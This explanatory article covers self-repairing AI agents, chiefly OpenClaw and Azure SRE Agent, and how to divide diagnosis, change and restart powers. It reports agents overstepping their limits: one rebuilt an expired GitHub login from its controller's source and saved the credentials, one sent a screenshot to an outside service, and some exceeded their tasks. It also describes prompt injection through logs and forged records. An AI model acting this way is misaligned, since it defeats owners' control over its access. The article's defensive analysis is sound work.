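# Self-modifying AI repair agents: limits on diagnosis, implementation and restart authority

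## What a self-repairing agent is and what it can be allowed to do

A repair agent is a program that uses a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to look for the cause of a software failure and propose or make a correction. The model reads error messages, logs and settings to work out what went wrong. In self-repair, the software being repaired includes the agent itself or something the agent depends on to run. For example, an assistant might edit its own settings file after a crash, or patch the library it uses to reach its model.

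A self-repairing agent can work on a failure when nobody with the right skills is awake. But its mistakes can disable or alter the program that is supposed to fix them. Both the benefit and the risk therefore depend heavily on which abilities the system's owner gives the agent.

### OpenClaw and a bad setting

OpenClaw is a free, open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and talk to through messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published its first version in November 2025. The assistant uses an outside language model that the owner chooses. According to the OpenClaw documentation, one long-lived process, the Gateway, runs on each machine and handles every messaging connection. The operating system's service manager (launchd on a Mac, systemd on Linux) restarts the Gateway if it stops.

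OpenClaw also ships with a built-in agent for setup and repair, which was called Crestodian until mid-2026 and now shares the product's name. OpenClaw's June 2026 manual page, *Crestodian*, describes a helper that stays reachable when the normal assistant is broken and can start even if the Gateway is down or the settings file is invalid. By the end of August, the developers had reversed this. In the later OpenClaw documentation, the built-in agent starts only after its language model has completed a real exchange, and a malformed settings file goes to `openclaw doctor`, a repair program that works without a model. Both pages are the developers' descriptions of their design and are not evidence of how well it works in use.

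In a hypothetical failure, the owner of an OpenClaw assistant edits the settings file by hand and types a word where the Gateway's port belongs (the number other programs on the machine use to reach it). Nothing happens at first because, according to the OpenClaw documentation, a running Gateway skips an invalid edit and keeps its current settings. Three days later the machine reboots, and the Gateway reads the file again, rejects it and does not start. The owner then sends the assistant a WhatsApp message and gets no reply.

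Engineers have standard terms for what happened here, many of them from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, which in this case was the silence on WhatsApp. A fault is the defect that causes the failure, in this case the word in the port setting. A fault can lie dormant before it has any effect, as this one did for three days.

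Diagnosis means searching for the fault that caused a failure, and implementation means changing code, settings or data to try to remove it. Recovery means restoring correct service, which can happen while the fault is still there. A restart stops a program and starts it again, so it rereads its code and settings. This often fixes failures caused by the program's temporary state, such as memory that has slowly filled up. It cannot fix a bad line in a file, and in this case a restart turned a dormant fault into a failure.

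A repair runs through these steps as a loop:

1. Somebody or something notices the failure.
2. The agent diagnoses it.
3. The agent chooses a remedy. It could correct the port, go back to an earlier copy of the file, or leave the matter to the owner.
4. The agent makes the change.
5. The agent checks the change, for instance by running a validator over the new file.
6. A restart brings the change into force, and a look at the running service shows whether the failure has gone.

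If the failure persists, the loop starts again with one more piece of evidence. Avižienis and colleagues call for repeating the original checks after any correction to find out whether it had undesired consequences. The OpenClaw documentation likewise advises running the repair, validating the settings, and only then restarting.

### From self-healing software to language-model agents

In 2001 IBM warned that computer systems were growing too complex for people to manage. Its head of research, Paul Horn, proposed "autonomic" computing, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates the heartbeat without conscious attention. Two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess, described an architecture for it in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). The architecture pairs each component, such as a database or a server, with an "autonomic manager" that repeats four steps: monitor, analyse,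 plan and execute. All four steps use a shared store of knowledge about the system.

Kephart and Chess give the example of an upgrade to an accounting system. The upgrade installs five new modules, and minutes later automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. The system immediately returns to its old version. A diagnostic component then uses the logs and the dependencies between modules to infer which of the three caused the problem, and sends a report to a human programmer, who debugs it. If the problem had a known remedy, the system would install the existing patch and test again. In both cases a person writes the correction, while the system finds the fault and chooses how to respond. Kephart and Chess also expected trust to grow in stages, with systems first collecting information, then giving advice, and only later acting on their own decisions.

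Six years later, *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced a program that writes the correction itself, using a method now known as GenProg. It takes a C program, at least one test that the program fails, and a set of tests that it passes. It then deletes, inserts and swaps statements, using only statements already in the program, and creates further variants from those that pass more tests. The first variant to pass every test is the repair, and a last step removes unnecessary changes. One small program for computing greatest common divisors looped forever when the first number was zero. GenProg inserted one line that made it exit after printing the answer. On ten programs totaling 63,000 lines, the method found repairs in under 200 seconds on average, though a repair that passes every test can still be wrong in cases the tests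 don't cover.

A language-model agent needs no catalogue of patches because it can write a remedy that appears nowhere in the existing program. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MicroRemed* by deliberately causing seven types of failure, including a configuration error, in three running systems. They gave each model a report that named the failed service and the type of failure, then automatically ran the repair script it wrote. Alibaba's Qwen3-Plus repaired about 30% of the failures when it had to write the script in one go, and about 39% when it worked within a set of cooperating agents that could probe the system and try again after a failed attempt. Those models are about a year old, and newer ones may well do better. The figures measure only repair, since the models were given the diagnosis.

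Most self-healing systems in use today apply fixed rules to restart failed processes or shift work to another machine, as Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues observe in *Rising From the Ashes* (2026). The researchers think agents could go further during a cyberattack by constructing a repair specific to the program and the attack.

### How self-repair differs

GenProg repaired other people's programs. When one of its variants misbehaved, GenProg discarded it and continued unaffected. The agents in MicroRemed were likewise meant to repair services that they did not run on.

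A self-repairing agent is not separate from the system it repairs. A change can alter the agent partway through the repair or loosen the rules that constrain it. The original failure may also stop the agent from running, leaving it unable to diagnose the problem. If the repair requires restarting the agent, it will be offline when the new version most needs to be checked.

The distance between a repair agent and the system it repairs depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Avižienis and colleagues call it maintenance when an external agent, such as a repairman, takes part, and fault tolerance when a system copes by itself. But they note that a machine and its repairman together form a larger system that tolerates faults. OpenClaw fits neither category neatly. Its built-in agent is separate from the Gateway and can investigate it when it is down. Yet the settings file that holds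 the Gateway's port also records which language model the agent uses, so an agent allowed to edit that file freely to correct the port could also change its own connection to the model.

### The power to read, to change and to restart

The repair loop uses three separate powers (diagnosis, implementation and restart), and a system's owner can grant one without the others. The example of the bad port setting shows how useful each power is.

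An agent with read access can open the settings file, check the Gateway's latest log entries, run the validator and report that the port setting contains a word instead of a number. The owner then corrects it. If the agent is wrong, the owner loses some time. Reading doesn't change the system, but it can expose passwords and private messages in the settings and logs.

The power to change lets the agent write the port number itself. Suppose the port used to be 19001 and the agent, which cannot know this, fills in OpenClaw's default of 18789. The file is now valid and passes every check, but the owner's other programs keep looking for the Gateway on 19001. The mistake does no harm until the Gateway is started, but the service manager may still be trying to start it, and the next attempt will use the edited file. An agent that can change a file that another program reloads automatically has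 part of the power to restart, even if its permissions don't include restarting.

The power to restart the Gateway is nearly useless here unless it includes choosing which version to start. According to the OpenClaw documentation, `openclaw doctor` can restore the last copy of the settings that worked. A Gateway started from that copy would answer messages again, but the owner would lose any good edits made since. Restart authority therefore includes deciding both whether to restart a system and which code and settings it starts with.

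An agent with all three powers could finish this repair overnight, and nobody would see the change before it took effect. OpenClaw's developers divided the powers. According to the OpenClaw documentation, the built-in agent can read without asking but needs the user's approval to write settings or restart the Gateway. It does all of this through typed operations, which are actions from a fixed list with parameters that ordinary code checks. When the agent helps a user choose a new port, it saves the choice but does not change the running Gateway, because a sudden change of address could cut off the conversation. Restarting takes a separate request. In the invented failure, however, the August version's agent has none of the three powers, because the file does not pass validation and the agent never starts.

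### Four dangers

The first danger is a wrong diagnosis. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so by their definition a diagnosis is somebody's judgement. An agent that investigates the silent assistant might find an old log entry about an expired WhatsApp login and conclude that the login is to blame. Every later step would then address the wrong problem. Success can also mislead. Kephart and Chess remark that some problems vanish without any satisfactory explanation, and if the agent changed something just before, the change will look like the cure.

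A correct diagnosis can also lead to a bad change. The agent might make the settings file valid by deleting the whole Gateway section, including the password requirement. Ciocarlie and colleagues warn more generally that a repair that keeps a program running past a security hole can be worse than a crash, for example if it lets an attacker past an authorisation check. Tests can miss damage they weren't designed to detect. After an overload of one service's processor, Zhang and colleagues check only that service's processor figures, so a script that fixed the overload but broke a neighbouring service would pass.

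Hostile text is a danger specific to agents that run on language models. These models do not reliably separate the material they are examining from instructions they should obey, and attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in the material, which is called prompt injection. A repair agent reads logs and error messages, and in a messaging assistant some of that text may come from strangers. One of them could send a message saying that the proper fix for connection errors is to switch off the password. An agent that can only read might pass on the bad advice, but one that can also change settings might act on it. OpenClaw has an emergency mode in which the owner sends repair commands over a messaging channel. According to its documentation, the developers keep the model out of this mode so that a compromised assistant cannot be used to change settings.

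The last danger is that the agent may disable itself. Suppose it corrects the port and also changes a model setting that looks out of date. Its next request to the model fails, so it can no longer undo the change. Avižienis and colleagues call fault tolerance a recursive concept because the mechanisms that deal with faults also need protection from faults. In June 2026, OpenClaw's developers still let the built-in agent, with the user's approval, run `doctor` repairs that rewrite settings. By August they had withdrawn that permission because such repairs can rewrite the model connection that the agent's session depends on. The user now has to leave the agent and run the repair from a terminal.

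## Diagnosis that changes nothing

Read-only diagnosis means finding the cause of a failure without changing the state of the system. Specifically, everything the system or a later check on it relies on must be the same as it would have been without the agent. Comparing the system before and after an investigation does not show whether the agent changed anything, because a running system also changes by itself as messages arrive and logs grow. A diagnosis that adds a line to an access log is normally still read-only, but one that locks a database and keeps another program waiting is not.

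Nobody can replay the same events without the investigation to see what it changed, so people use easier tests. They check whether a tool is labelled "read-only", whether the agent's account has write permission, or whether the system's state stayed the same. An investigation can pass one of these tests and fail another.

A tool's label is the weakest evidence that it changes nothing. OpenClaw's repair program, `openclaw doctor`, has two easily confused modes that ask the user no questions. According to OpenClaw's documentation, `--non-interactive` only skips the questions, while `--lint` never writes anything, not even the migrations (updates of old settings or data to a new format) that the developers consider safe. An agent that used `--non-interactive` by mistake could alter files during what looked like a check-up. A label also covers only the effects that the tool's author thought of.

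Permissions are stronger evidence because they hold even if the model or the tool misbehaves. Microsoft's Azure cloud, for instance, has a built-in Reader role. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on work with AI agents at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. It recommends enforcing the line between reading and writing in a gateway, a separate program between the agent's computer and the system that controls the instruments. The restriction then applies to every script the agent runs, and no change to the agent's own code can lift it. Checks inside individual tools serve as a second layer. But an account that cannot write can still send a request that makes another program write.

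Engineers can test directly whether a diagnostic command changes the system by running it on an idle copy and comparing the files and processes before and after. Because the copy is idle, any difference almost certainly comes from the command. This is the only test that checks what the definition requires, but it detects changes only in what the engineers thought to compare.

### Side effects of reading

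OpenClaw keeps its session history in SQLite, a database stored in ordinary files. In one common mode, SQLite writes recent changes to one side file and uses another to coordinate the programs that have the database open. According to OpenClaw's manual page *Update repair and recovery*, even a read-only connection can create or change these side files. The command `openclaw update cleanup` permanently deletes old copies of data left over from an upgrade, but first checks that the database now in use has not changed. A monitoring script that keeps listing the sessions can therefore make this check fail even though the content of the sessions has not changed.

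In this case the connection was labeled correctly and the data stayed the same, but the side files changed, and a later step depended on them. The harm is small, since the cleanup refuses to go ahead and the owner has to stop the readers and start again. Stricter permissions could create another problem, because SQLite may be unable to open such a database from an account that cannot write to its folder. The developers instead designed the preview that owners run before a cleanup to open no databases. It reads only the settings and the records of what the upgrade left behind.

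Running a program's tests can help find a fault, but it also executes code that may write files, fill a database or send real messages. At mabl, which sells software-testing tools, four repair agents ran their test suites at the same time on one machine, which ran out of memory and crashed. The agents were testing fixes, but running the same tests for diagnosis would have used just as much memory. The company now runs such tests only in an isolated environment. Read-only diagnosis can include tests on a separate copy, because the copy is not the system under study. But the copy must not share a database, disk or passwords with the original, or the tests can reach the original through whatever they share.

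Plugins cause a similar problem. A plugin is an add-on, often from an outside developer, whose code runs when the main program loads it. An agent can list the installed plugins by reading a file. If it loads them to find out what each one offers, it runs their code with all the permissions of the program's account, and one of those plugins may be what broke the system. OpenClaw's built-in agent starts without loading the plugins' commands. The ordinary `openclaw status` command also leaves plugin checks and other heavy checks to slower options, according to OpenClaw's *CLI commands*.

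Queries can also hurt a server that is already under strain. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Claude's maker, Anthropic, says Claude's great strength during an outage is that it can query every source of measurements in parallel, faster than any person. But every query uses some of the capacity of the machine that answers it. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run computer services, lists resource-heavy scans, irrelevant probes and repeated loops among the ways such agents go wrong. No label or permission prevents this, because each query really is a read.

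The usual defence is a budget. Du and colleagues advise limiting parallel investigations according to the service's capacity and capping the request rate and the time or cost. They also describe a tool server that keeps reads from interfering with an experiment. When an agent asks for a motor's position, the control system answers in the background while the experiment continues. A request to move the motor needs the single slot that the experiment occupies, so the control system refuses it. This protection covers only commands that pass through the control system, so an operator who moves the motor by hand bypasses it.

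### Reading secrets

Reading a password does not change the system, so it passes all three tests. But if the password belongs to an account with write access, the agent could use it to change the system despite having read-only permissions. Anyone who obtained the agent's records could use the password too. When the agent runs on an outside model, it also sends whatever it reads to the company that hosts the model.

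OpenClaw's built-in agent can call up a detailed inventory that shows whether each key or token is present but withholds its value. That is enough for most diagnoses. A missing key explains why a connection fails, and seeing the value would add little because a model can't tell by looking at a random string whether it is the right key. However, the inventory doesn't distinguish an expired key from a working one. Ordinary code can largely solve this by trying the key once and reporting only whether it worked.

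When the agent asks for one setting, OpenClaw blanks out sensitive values in the whole file before picking out the requested line. If it extracted the value first, a password would no longer have its setting's name attached, and a filter that goes by names would miss it. OpenClaw also prepares diagnostic excerpts after a failed update, and it removes secrets from them before cutting them to length, because a filter may not recognize part of a key.

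*GHSA 8mh7 phf8 xgfm*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw that OpenClaw's developers fixed in version 2026.2.14. Clients with only read permission could use a status request to obtain credentials they were not supposed to see. The request reported whether each skill (an add-on that teaches the assistant a task) had the settings it needed, but the reply also included the values of those settings. If a skill required the whole Discord section, the reply could contain the token that controls the owner's Discord bot. The corrected reply contains only the name of each setting and whether the requirement is met.

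### Why stop at the diagnosis

Du and colleagues call read-only diagnosis "a useful operational boundary in its own right". An agent can find which part has failed, name a cause that the evidence supports, or propose a test that would decide between two explanations, while an administrator remains responsible for any change. In their example, transfers from several computers to a shared storage service have stalled. Agents examine the computers, the network and the storage at the same time and find that somebody changed the access rules on the storage side. The operator then receives the finding and a narrow proposal. If agents had repaired each computer separately, they would have made several changes in the wrong place.

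Much of the work in an outage is finding the cause, so an agent that does only this can still save time. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an engineer who learned at ten in the evening that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. He used to set aside an hour to investigate and fix such a problem. This time he asked Claude, which found that the tests had disappeared when somebody switched on a feature that morning. Anthropic sells the model and chose this single example, which shows that such a diagnosis is possible but not how often Claude succeeds.

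Du and colleagues also advise keeping separate records of the diagnosis, the proposed change, the authorised execution and the verified recovery. If a log contains only the line "port corrected, Gateway fixed" and the assistant is still not responding the next day, the owner cannot tell whether the agent misread the fault, proposed the wrong port, never made the change, or made it and did not check the result. With four records, the owner can see where the repair went wrong. Some evidence suggests that separate records also help within the diagnosis itself. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which researchers split the search for a cause into four logged stages. They could then identify the stage that had failed and rerun the process from there with a correction.

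A useful record of a diagnosis includes what the agent could not check. Du and colleagues at Argonne want the software to distinguish a check that ran and found nothing from one that could not run because an instrument, a permission or a connection was missing. An empty error log is a good sign only if the program that collects errors was working. Similarly, when OpenClaw's quick status command skips the assistant's memory system, it marks the system as "not checked" instead of "unavailable". Du and colleagues base their advice on experience with agents that run instruments. For repairs to networks and servers it is a proposal, and they report no measured results.

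A process that starts as read-only diagnosis can easily gain the power to make changes when one program hands over to another. OpenClaw's *Triage* describes a command that runs read-only checks and writes a prompt for an agent to debug the installation. After a failed interactive update, OpenClaw automatically opens triage and immediately starts a coding agent, such as Claude Code, with that agent's existing approval settings. OpenClaw gives the agent the record of the failed update and leaves it to run the checks. Depending on those settings, the agent investigating the failure may also be free to make changes.

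### How good the diagnoses are

Agents are better at reporting what happened than at explaining why. mabl uses one agent to review another's work from a transcript, without access to the code. By the company's own count, the reviewer is right about symptoms nearly every time and about causes roughly 75 to 80% of the time. In one case, it reported that the server was failing to delete a step in a test. An agent with access to the code found that the deletion had worked and that a later process was putting the step back. A repair based on the first report would have made the program retry a deletion that had never failed. mabl therefore requires the agent with code access to confirm every proposed cause before anyone writes a fix.

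Palcuie found the same split at Anthropic. On New Year's Eve he asked Claude about a rise in server errors. Claude traced the errors to requests that each contained exactly 22 images, found about 200 accounts sending them, and then found about 4,000 accounts created in the same way. It concluded that the real problem was fraud, whereas Palcuie says he would have reported an ordinary bug.

Palcuie's example of failure concerns the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that saves a model's servers from processing the same text again for every word they produce. If the servers lose this cache, they have to redo a great deal of work at once. On Palcuie's graphs, requests then roughly double just as errors appear. Claude concludes that demand has outgrown capacity and that Anthropic needs more servers. He has corrected it six or seven times. He says that writing the lesson into its instructions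 helps with this failure, but Claude still confuses correlation with cause in others. He also worries that a new colleague would believe Claude's explanation. Palcuie was speaking about models from early 2026 and before, and newer ones may do better.

Even an agent that read the data perfectly could not always identify the cause from reading alone. Two lines on a graph that rise together fit several explanations, and sometimes the only way to choose between them is to change something and see what happens. Palcuie recommends undoing a suspect update, if that is easy, and watching whether the errors fall. This is often the quickest test of a diagnosis, but it is no longer read-only. An agent that must not touch the live system can run the experiment on a copy, if one exists, or describe it and leave it to someone with the authority to run it.

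Comparing runs that fail with runs that work gets closer to the cause without changing the live system. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) presents FORECAST, a program that does this. Its example is a small function that should return the middle one of three numbers. An older method counts which lines run most often in failing tests and points to line 6, but line 6 also runs in a test that passes. The failing test differs in that the second number is smaller than the first when the program reaches that line, and a programmer needs to know this to repair the function.

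FORECAST runs the failing tests and the passing tests that use some of the same code. It records which branches each run takes, how values compare and which functions call which. Wherever failing and passing runs diverge, it selects the condition that best separates them. It then puts these conditions in the order they occur and adds the resulting "cause chain" to the bug report. The process uses no language model and takes a median of 40 minutes of machine time per bug.

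The researchers tested five repair agents with and without the diagnosis on all 300 bug reports in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from real open-source projects. Each agent used two models.

| Model | Resolved without the diagnosis | Resolved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.5% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 31.2% | 56.1% |

The agents did about as well with the cause chain of a different bug as with no diagnosis, so the extra text alone does not explain the gain. Most of the gain also disappeared when the researchers shuffled the causes or gave only their locations. This suggests that poor diagnosis was holding these agents back more than poor programming was.

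FORECAST needs a test that reproduces the failure, and an agent facing a new failure at night usually has no such test. The researchers used tests written by the projects' own developers, which the benchmark also uses to grade the repairs. The benefit does not come merely from having these tests, since the one agent of the five that already ran them by itself gained the most. Smytzek and colleagues also stress that their causes separate failing runs from passing ones, and that they have not proved that removing a cause would prevent the failure. Proving this would take an experiment that alters the program's state.

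Broader measurements of diagnosis in running services are harder to interpret. In *Can LLMs replace on call SREs today?*, Palacin and Brown (2025) gave five models the records of four staged faults and concluded that models could not yet find causes on their own. Those models are now well over a year old, and ClickHouse, the company behind the test, sells a database for such records. ITBench gives agents tasks in running services, and OpenRCA 2.0 labels each step between cause and failure, so evaluators can tell a lucky guess from a sound explanation. According to *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, ORCA-bench has shown that giving agents the source code changes every measure of their performance, which fits mabl's experience. The survey also cautions that injected faults do not occur in the same proportions as natural ones. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and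 AIOps* (2026) adds that evaluations still do not penalize unsafe actions by an agent whose final diagnosis is correct.

### When to call the agent

An agent can diagnose a failure only if something calls it. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested how well agents can write their own alarms. They had agents write programs that then ran without a model, for tasks such as playing an arcade game, adding and removing servers as demand changed, or compiling a daily report from several applications. The researchers asked the agents to include runtime checks on the assumptions behind each program's rules. They then changed something in the environment, such as the effect of an action or the meaning of a reply, and counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original score.

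The checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed 52% of the failures in the game Seaquest, 55% in the game Kangaroo, 64% in the server task and 89% in the report task. They caught every failure only in a survival game, which had just eight. The researchers also called Codex back to failures the checks had missed, without telling it what had changed. It repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the server task and all 55 in the report task. So Codex could usually fix the problem but had not written a check that would detect it. When the researchers replayed the deployments, even a perfect repairer recovered almost none of the lost value if it had to wait for the program's own checks.

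The checks missed failures mainly because they covered too little. When the researchers added checks on 32 other relations in the recorded data, even randomly chosen ones, most of the misses disappeared. Explaining the purpose of the checks also helped Codex. The standard instructions for the games and the server task did not mention that an alarm would call the program's author back. After the researchers told Codex that only its checks could call it back, its new programs missed 6% of the Seaquest failures instead of 69%, and none in the report task instead of 95%. Three open models still missed at least 84% after the same explanation, so better instructions do not solve the problem for every model.

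These were simulated tasks, and a few changes caused most of the failures in Seaquest, but the results still suggest fairly clearly that the signal that calls a repair agent should come from outside the program the agent wrote and should measure the result people care about. A one-line rule that raised an alarm when a program's successes fell below half their normal number missed only 7 to 9% of failures in the two arcade games and the server task. For the OpenClaw assistant in the earlier example, a similar check might send a test message every hour from another machine and raise an alarm if no reply arrives. No such rule was available in the report task because the program could not detect whether its report was correct.

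A monitor that catches nearly every failure also tends to raise false alarms. Cao and colleagues built a general monitor that learned what normal records looked like. It missed no failures in the server task, but it raised an alarm in 52% of the cases where the environment had changed and the program still worked. If each alarm calls an agent that can rewrite the program, many of those calls put a working program at risk. If the agent can only read, a false alarm uses some computing time and perhaps a person's attention. Reading unlabelled records, Codex correctly judged the program to be failing in 94% of failing Seaquest episodes, and wrongly did so in 9% of episodes where the change was harmless. Read-only diagnosis therefore makes a low alarm threshold practical.

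### Planted text in the logs

Outsiders write part of a system's logs. When someone requests a file from a cloud service, the log records the name of the file and a description of the visitor's software, both of which the visitor chooses. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which proposes agents that investigate break-ins, assumes that an attacker can put text of their choice into the records the agent reads. Accurate logging makes this easier because it copies the attacker's text exactly.

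*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work in which researchers sent requests that left misleading entries in a running system's records. The agents responsible for the system read the entries and damaged its security. The researchers then added a filter that accounts for the structure of the records, and it blocked these attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work. Attackers who know about a filter can look for ways around it, so blocking one set of attacks does not establish how well it will work against later ones.

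Such a filter can separate the log fields that the service writes, such as the time, from those the visitor supplies, as *Agentic Cloud Decoys* recommends. Software should shorten the visitor's fields, neutralise special characters, and mark the text as data before it reaches the model. Code that links events should never use these fields in raw form. The prototype separates the fields in only one place, so this is mostly a design rather than a tested defence. Documents written by colleagues need similar care. According to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, repair tickets and instructions for staff may be out of date or malicious, and should never be enough to authorise a privileged action.

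Filtering does little against a false record that contains no instruction. *HunterAgent* (2026) tested a system that reconstructs an attacker's steps from several kinds of records. When the researchers added forged network records amounting to 5% of a day's traffic, the share of reconstructed steps that were correct fell from about 90% to 82%. The forgeries were formatted like ordinary entries, so a filter had no suspicious wording to remove. An agent is more likely to notice such a forgery if it compares the record with one the attacker could not reach.

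An agent without write access can still mislead someone who has it. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* lists automation bias among the known failures, where people accept a diagnosis because it is fluent, even when the evidence is uncertain. An agent that can read secrets and send messages could also be tricked into revealing those secrets without changing any files.

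## Passing from diagnosis to change: separate permissions and approval

After a diagnosis, somebody or something has to make the change. The simplest arrangement is to let the agent that found the fault correct it too, since it already has the details. The argument against this has four steps:

1. To diagnose a failure, an agent has to read material that outsiders can influence, such as logs and error messages.
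2. This material can mislead the agent.
3. A misled agent can do as much damage as its permissions allow.
4. The agent that reads the material should therefore not have permission to change the system.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) bases a design on this reasoning, which goes back to computer security research of the 1970s. A "planner" reads documents, web pages and emails and can propose actions, but cannot run powerful tools. Those tools are run by a "worker" that receives only labelled summaries or extracted fields. The planner cannot carry out an attack, so the design does not depend on a model noticing one.

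An agent can find some faults without reading anything an outsider wrote. It needs only the owner's settings file and the validator to find the word in the port setting. But the evidence for an expired login or a failing connection is usually in the logs, which also contain text from strangers. Keeping the agent away from the logs would avoid the danger from that text but prevent many diagnoses.

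Prompt injection is one way this material can mislead an agent. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) traces the weakness in OpenClaw-like assistants to keeping the user's instructions and the contents of files in a single context.

A diagnosis can be wrong even when no attacker is involved. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) analysed failed attempts by language models to repair regressions, which are faults that a later change introduces into working code. Wrong diagnosis accounted for 44% of the failures. In one case, the name of a test, `leftInputUnclosed()`, led the model to focus on a line that closes an input. The model removed the line or put a condition around it, and missed the real cause. Those models are more than a year old, but misleading names are still common in code.

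Permissions limit the damage an agent can do only if they cover everything the agent can get hold of. *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (Mehta, 2026) describes an early test of Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for investigating and repairing services in its cloud. When the agent's temporary GitHub credential expired, the agent read the source code of the program that controlled it, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new credentials for later use.

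Permissions also don't keep an agent to its task. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed in the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to. An agent without write access can still leak data. When Microsoft asked its agent to interpret a screenshot but gave it no tool for viewing images, the agent sent the screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.

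The argument supports taking the power to make changes away from the reader, but a reader without that power can still do harm. The argument also leaves open what happens when the reader's conclusions reach whoever has that power.

### When the report is wrong

A misled agent writes a misleading report. If the implementer trusts it, the harmful change happens anyway, just from a different account.

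Agents sometimes trust such reports. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gave coding agents a plausible but wrong explanation of a bug. Some agents resisted it and worked from the correct information, some let it steer them towards the wrong part of the program, and some adopted it completely. One of the agents that adopted it edited a function called `make_bytes` to fix a problem that did not exist, although what it had seen contradicted the explanation.

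This seems to conflict with Smytzek and colleagues' finding that the diagnosis of a different bug in the same project did repair agents no detectable harm. But that diagnosis had nothing to do with the failure at hand, so an agent could easily ignore it. An attacker would write a diagnosis that plausibly explained the failure.

One solution, described in *Twin Agent* (2026), is to hide what the reading agent found from the agent with the power to act. The acting agent handles only a placeholder, and ordinary code fills in the real value when the action runs. This works for a task such as forwarding a document, where the plan does not depend on the document's contents. In a repair, the findings determine what needs to change, so the implementer has to learn something about them. The alternative in *Twin Agent* is to pass on a restricted version of the information.

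For the port fault, the restricted version could be a short form with fixed fields:

- the setting at fault and its present value
- the validator's error
- the proposed value
- where the proposed value came from

The diagnostic report has no field for a stranger's advice to switch off the password, but it can still contain a wrong value, so the implementer also has to check the evidence. It can run the validator itself and open the last settings file that worked. If the report proposes OpenClaw's default port of 18789 and the old file contains 19001, the implementer rejects the report. Similarly, mabl requires an agent with access to the code to confirm every proposed cause.

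As with forged logs, the implementer needs evidence that the source of the error could not have influenced. The check also takes extra time because it repeats part of the investigation. This is probably worthwhile for most repairs, since confirming a named cause takes much less work than finding it.

### Phases, agents and accounts

Developers have tried to separate diagnosis from change in several ways, and they do not all hold when the model is misled.

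The weakest way to separate diagnosis from change is to have one agent work in phases. *RepairAgent* (Bouzenia, Devanbu and Pradel, 2024) describes an early example that ran on GPT-3.5. The agent had three main states: understanding the bug, collecting information for a fix, and trying to fix it. Each state had its own tools, so the agent could not, for example, search for reusable code while still forming a first hypothesis. But the agent could move freely between states, and calling the tool that writes a patch moved it into the fixing state, so a misled model could start changing code at any time.

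The phases were meant to improve the repairs, and they seem to have done so. On a sample of 100 bugs, the agent correctly fixed 21 with the phases and 14 without them, at roughly half the cost. Without the phases, it often proposed a fix before gathering any information. A container, rather than the phases, protected the surrounding system by isolating the agent's commands. The tool also reversed any patch that failed the tests.

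In a stricter version, ordinary code could keep the agent in the diagnostic phase until somebody releases it. That would prevent early changes, but the text that misled the model would still be in its context when the fixing phase began.

Separate agents solve this because the implementer starts with a fresh context and sees only the report. The separation fails if both agents run under the same account, since the reader can then run the same commands as the implementer or edit its instructions. Agents can also defeat the separation by working together. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites a warning that agents, unlike people, can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through one another.

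*L3M* (2026) presents a system for running agents that extend their own abilities. Under one built-in rule, an agent can pass permissions to agents it has started but can never grant any to itself. Developers can also set up two agents, one that can build a program but not run it and another that can run the program but not alter it.

Of these arrangements, only separate accounts still block changes when text in a log misleads the model. If the agent that reads the log has an account without write permission, the operating system or cloud refuses any change it attempts. That agent must also have no way to obtain the other account's credentials, as Microsoft's agent did with its GitHub login. Giving one agent both accounts and telling it to use the right one would achieve nothing. The best arrangement combines separate accounts with separate agents, so that the implementer has its own permissions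 and has not read the misleading text.

### How Azure SRE Agent divides the powers

Azure SRE Agent has its own account in Microsoft's cloud, and its owner chooses one of two levels for it. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, an agent at the Reader level can see resources, measurements and logs. At the Privileged level it can also change the kinds of resources it looks after. A second setting, the run mode, determines whether the agent asks before it acts. According to Microsoft, the two settings combine as follows when the agent wants to change something in Azure:

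| Permission level | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Asks to borrow a person's permissions | Asks to borrow a person's permissions |
| Privileged | Waits for approval, then acts | Acts at once and reports |

The agent-wide setting defaults to Review mode, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous. The agent-wide setting applies only to plans and tasks that have no mode of their own, so an owner who sees "Review" on the main settings page may still have plans that act without approval. Review mode also covers only operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails or post to Microsoft Teams without showing an approval button, unless the owner adds other controls.

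Mehta describes stricter controls than this documentation does. He wrote in August 2026 that every change currently needs human approval and that the system blocks deletions. Both sources describe what Microsoft intends, and neither includes measurements of how well the controls work.

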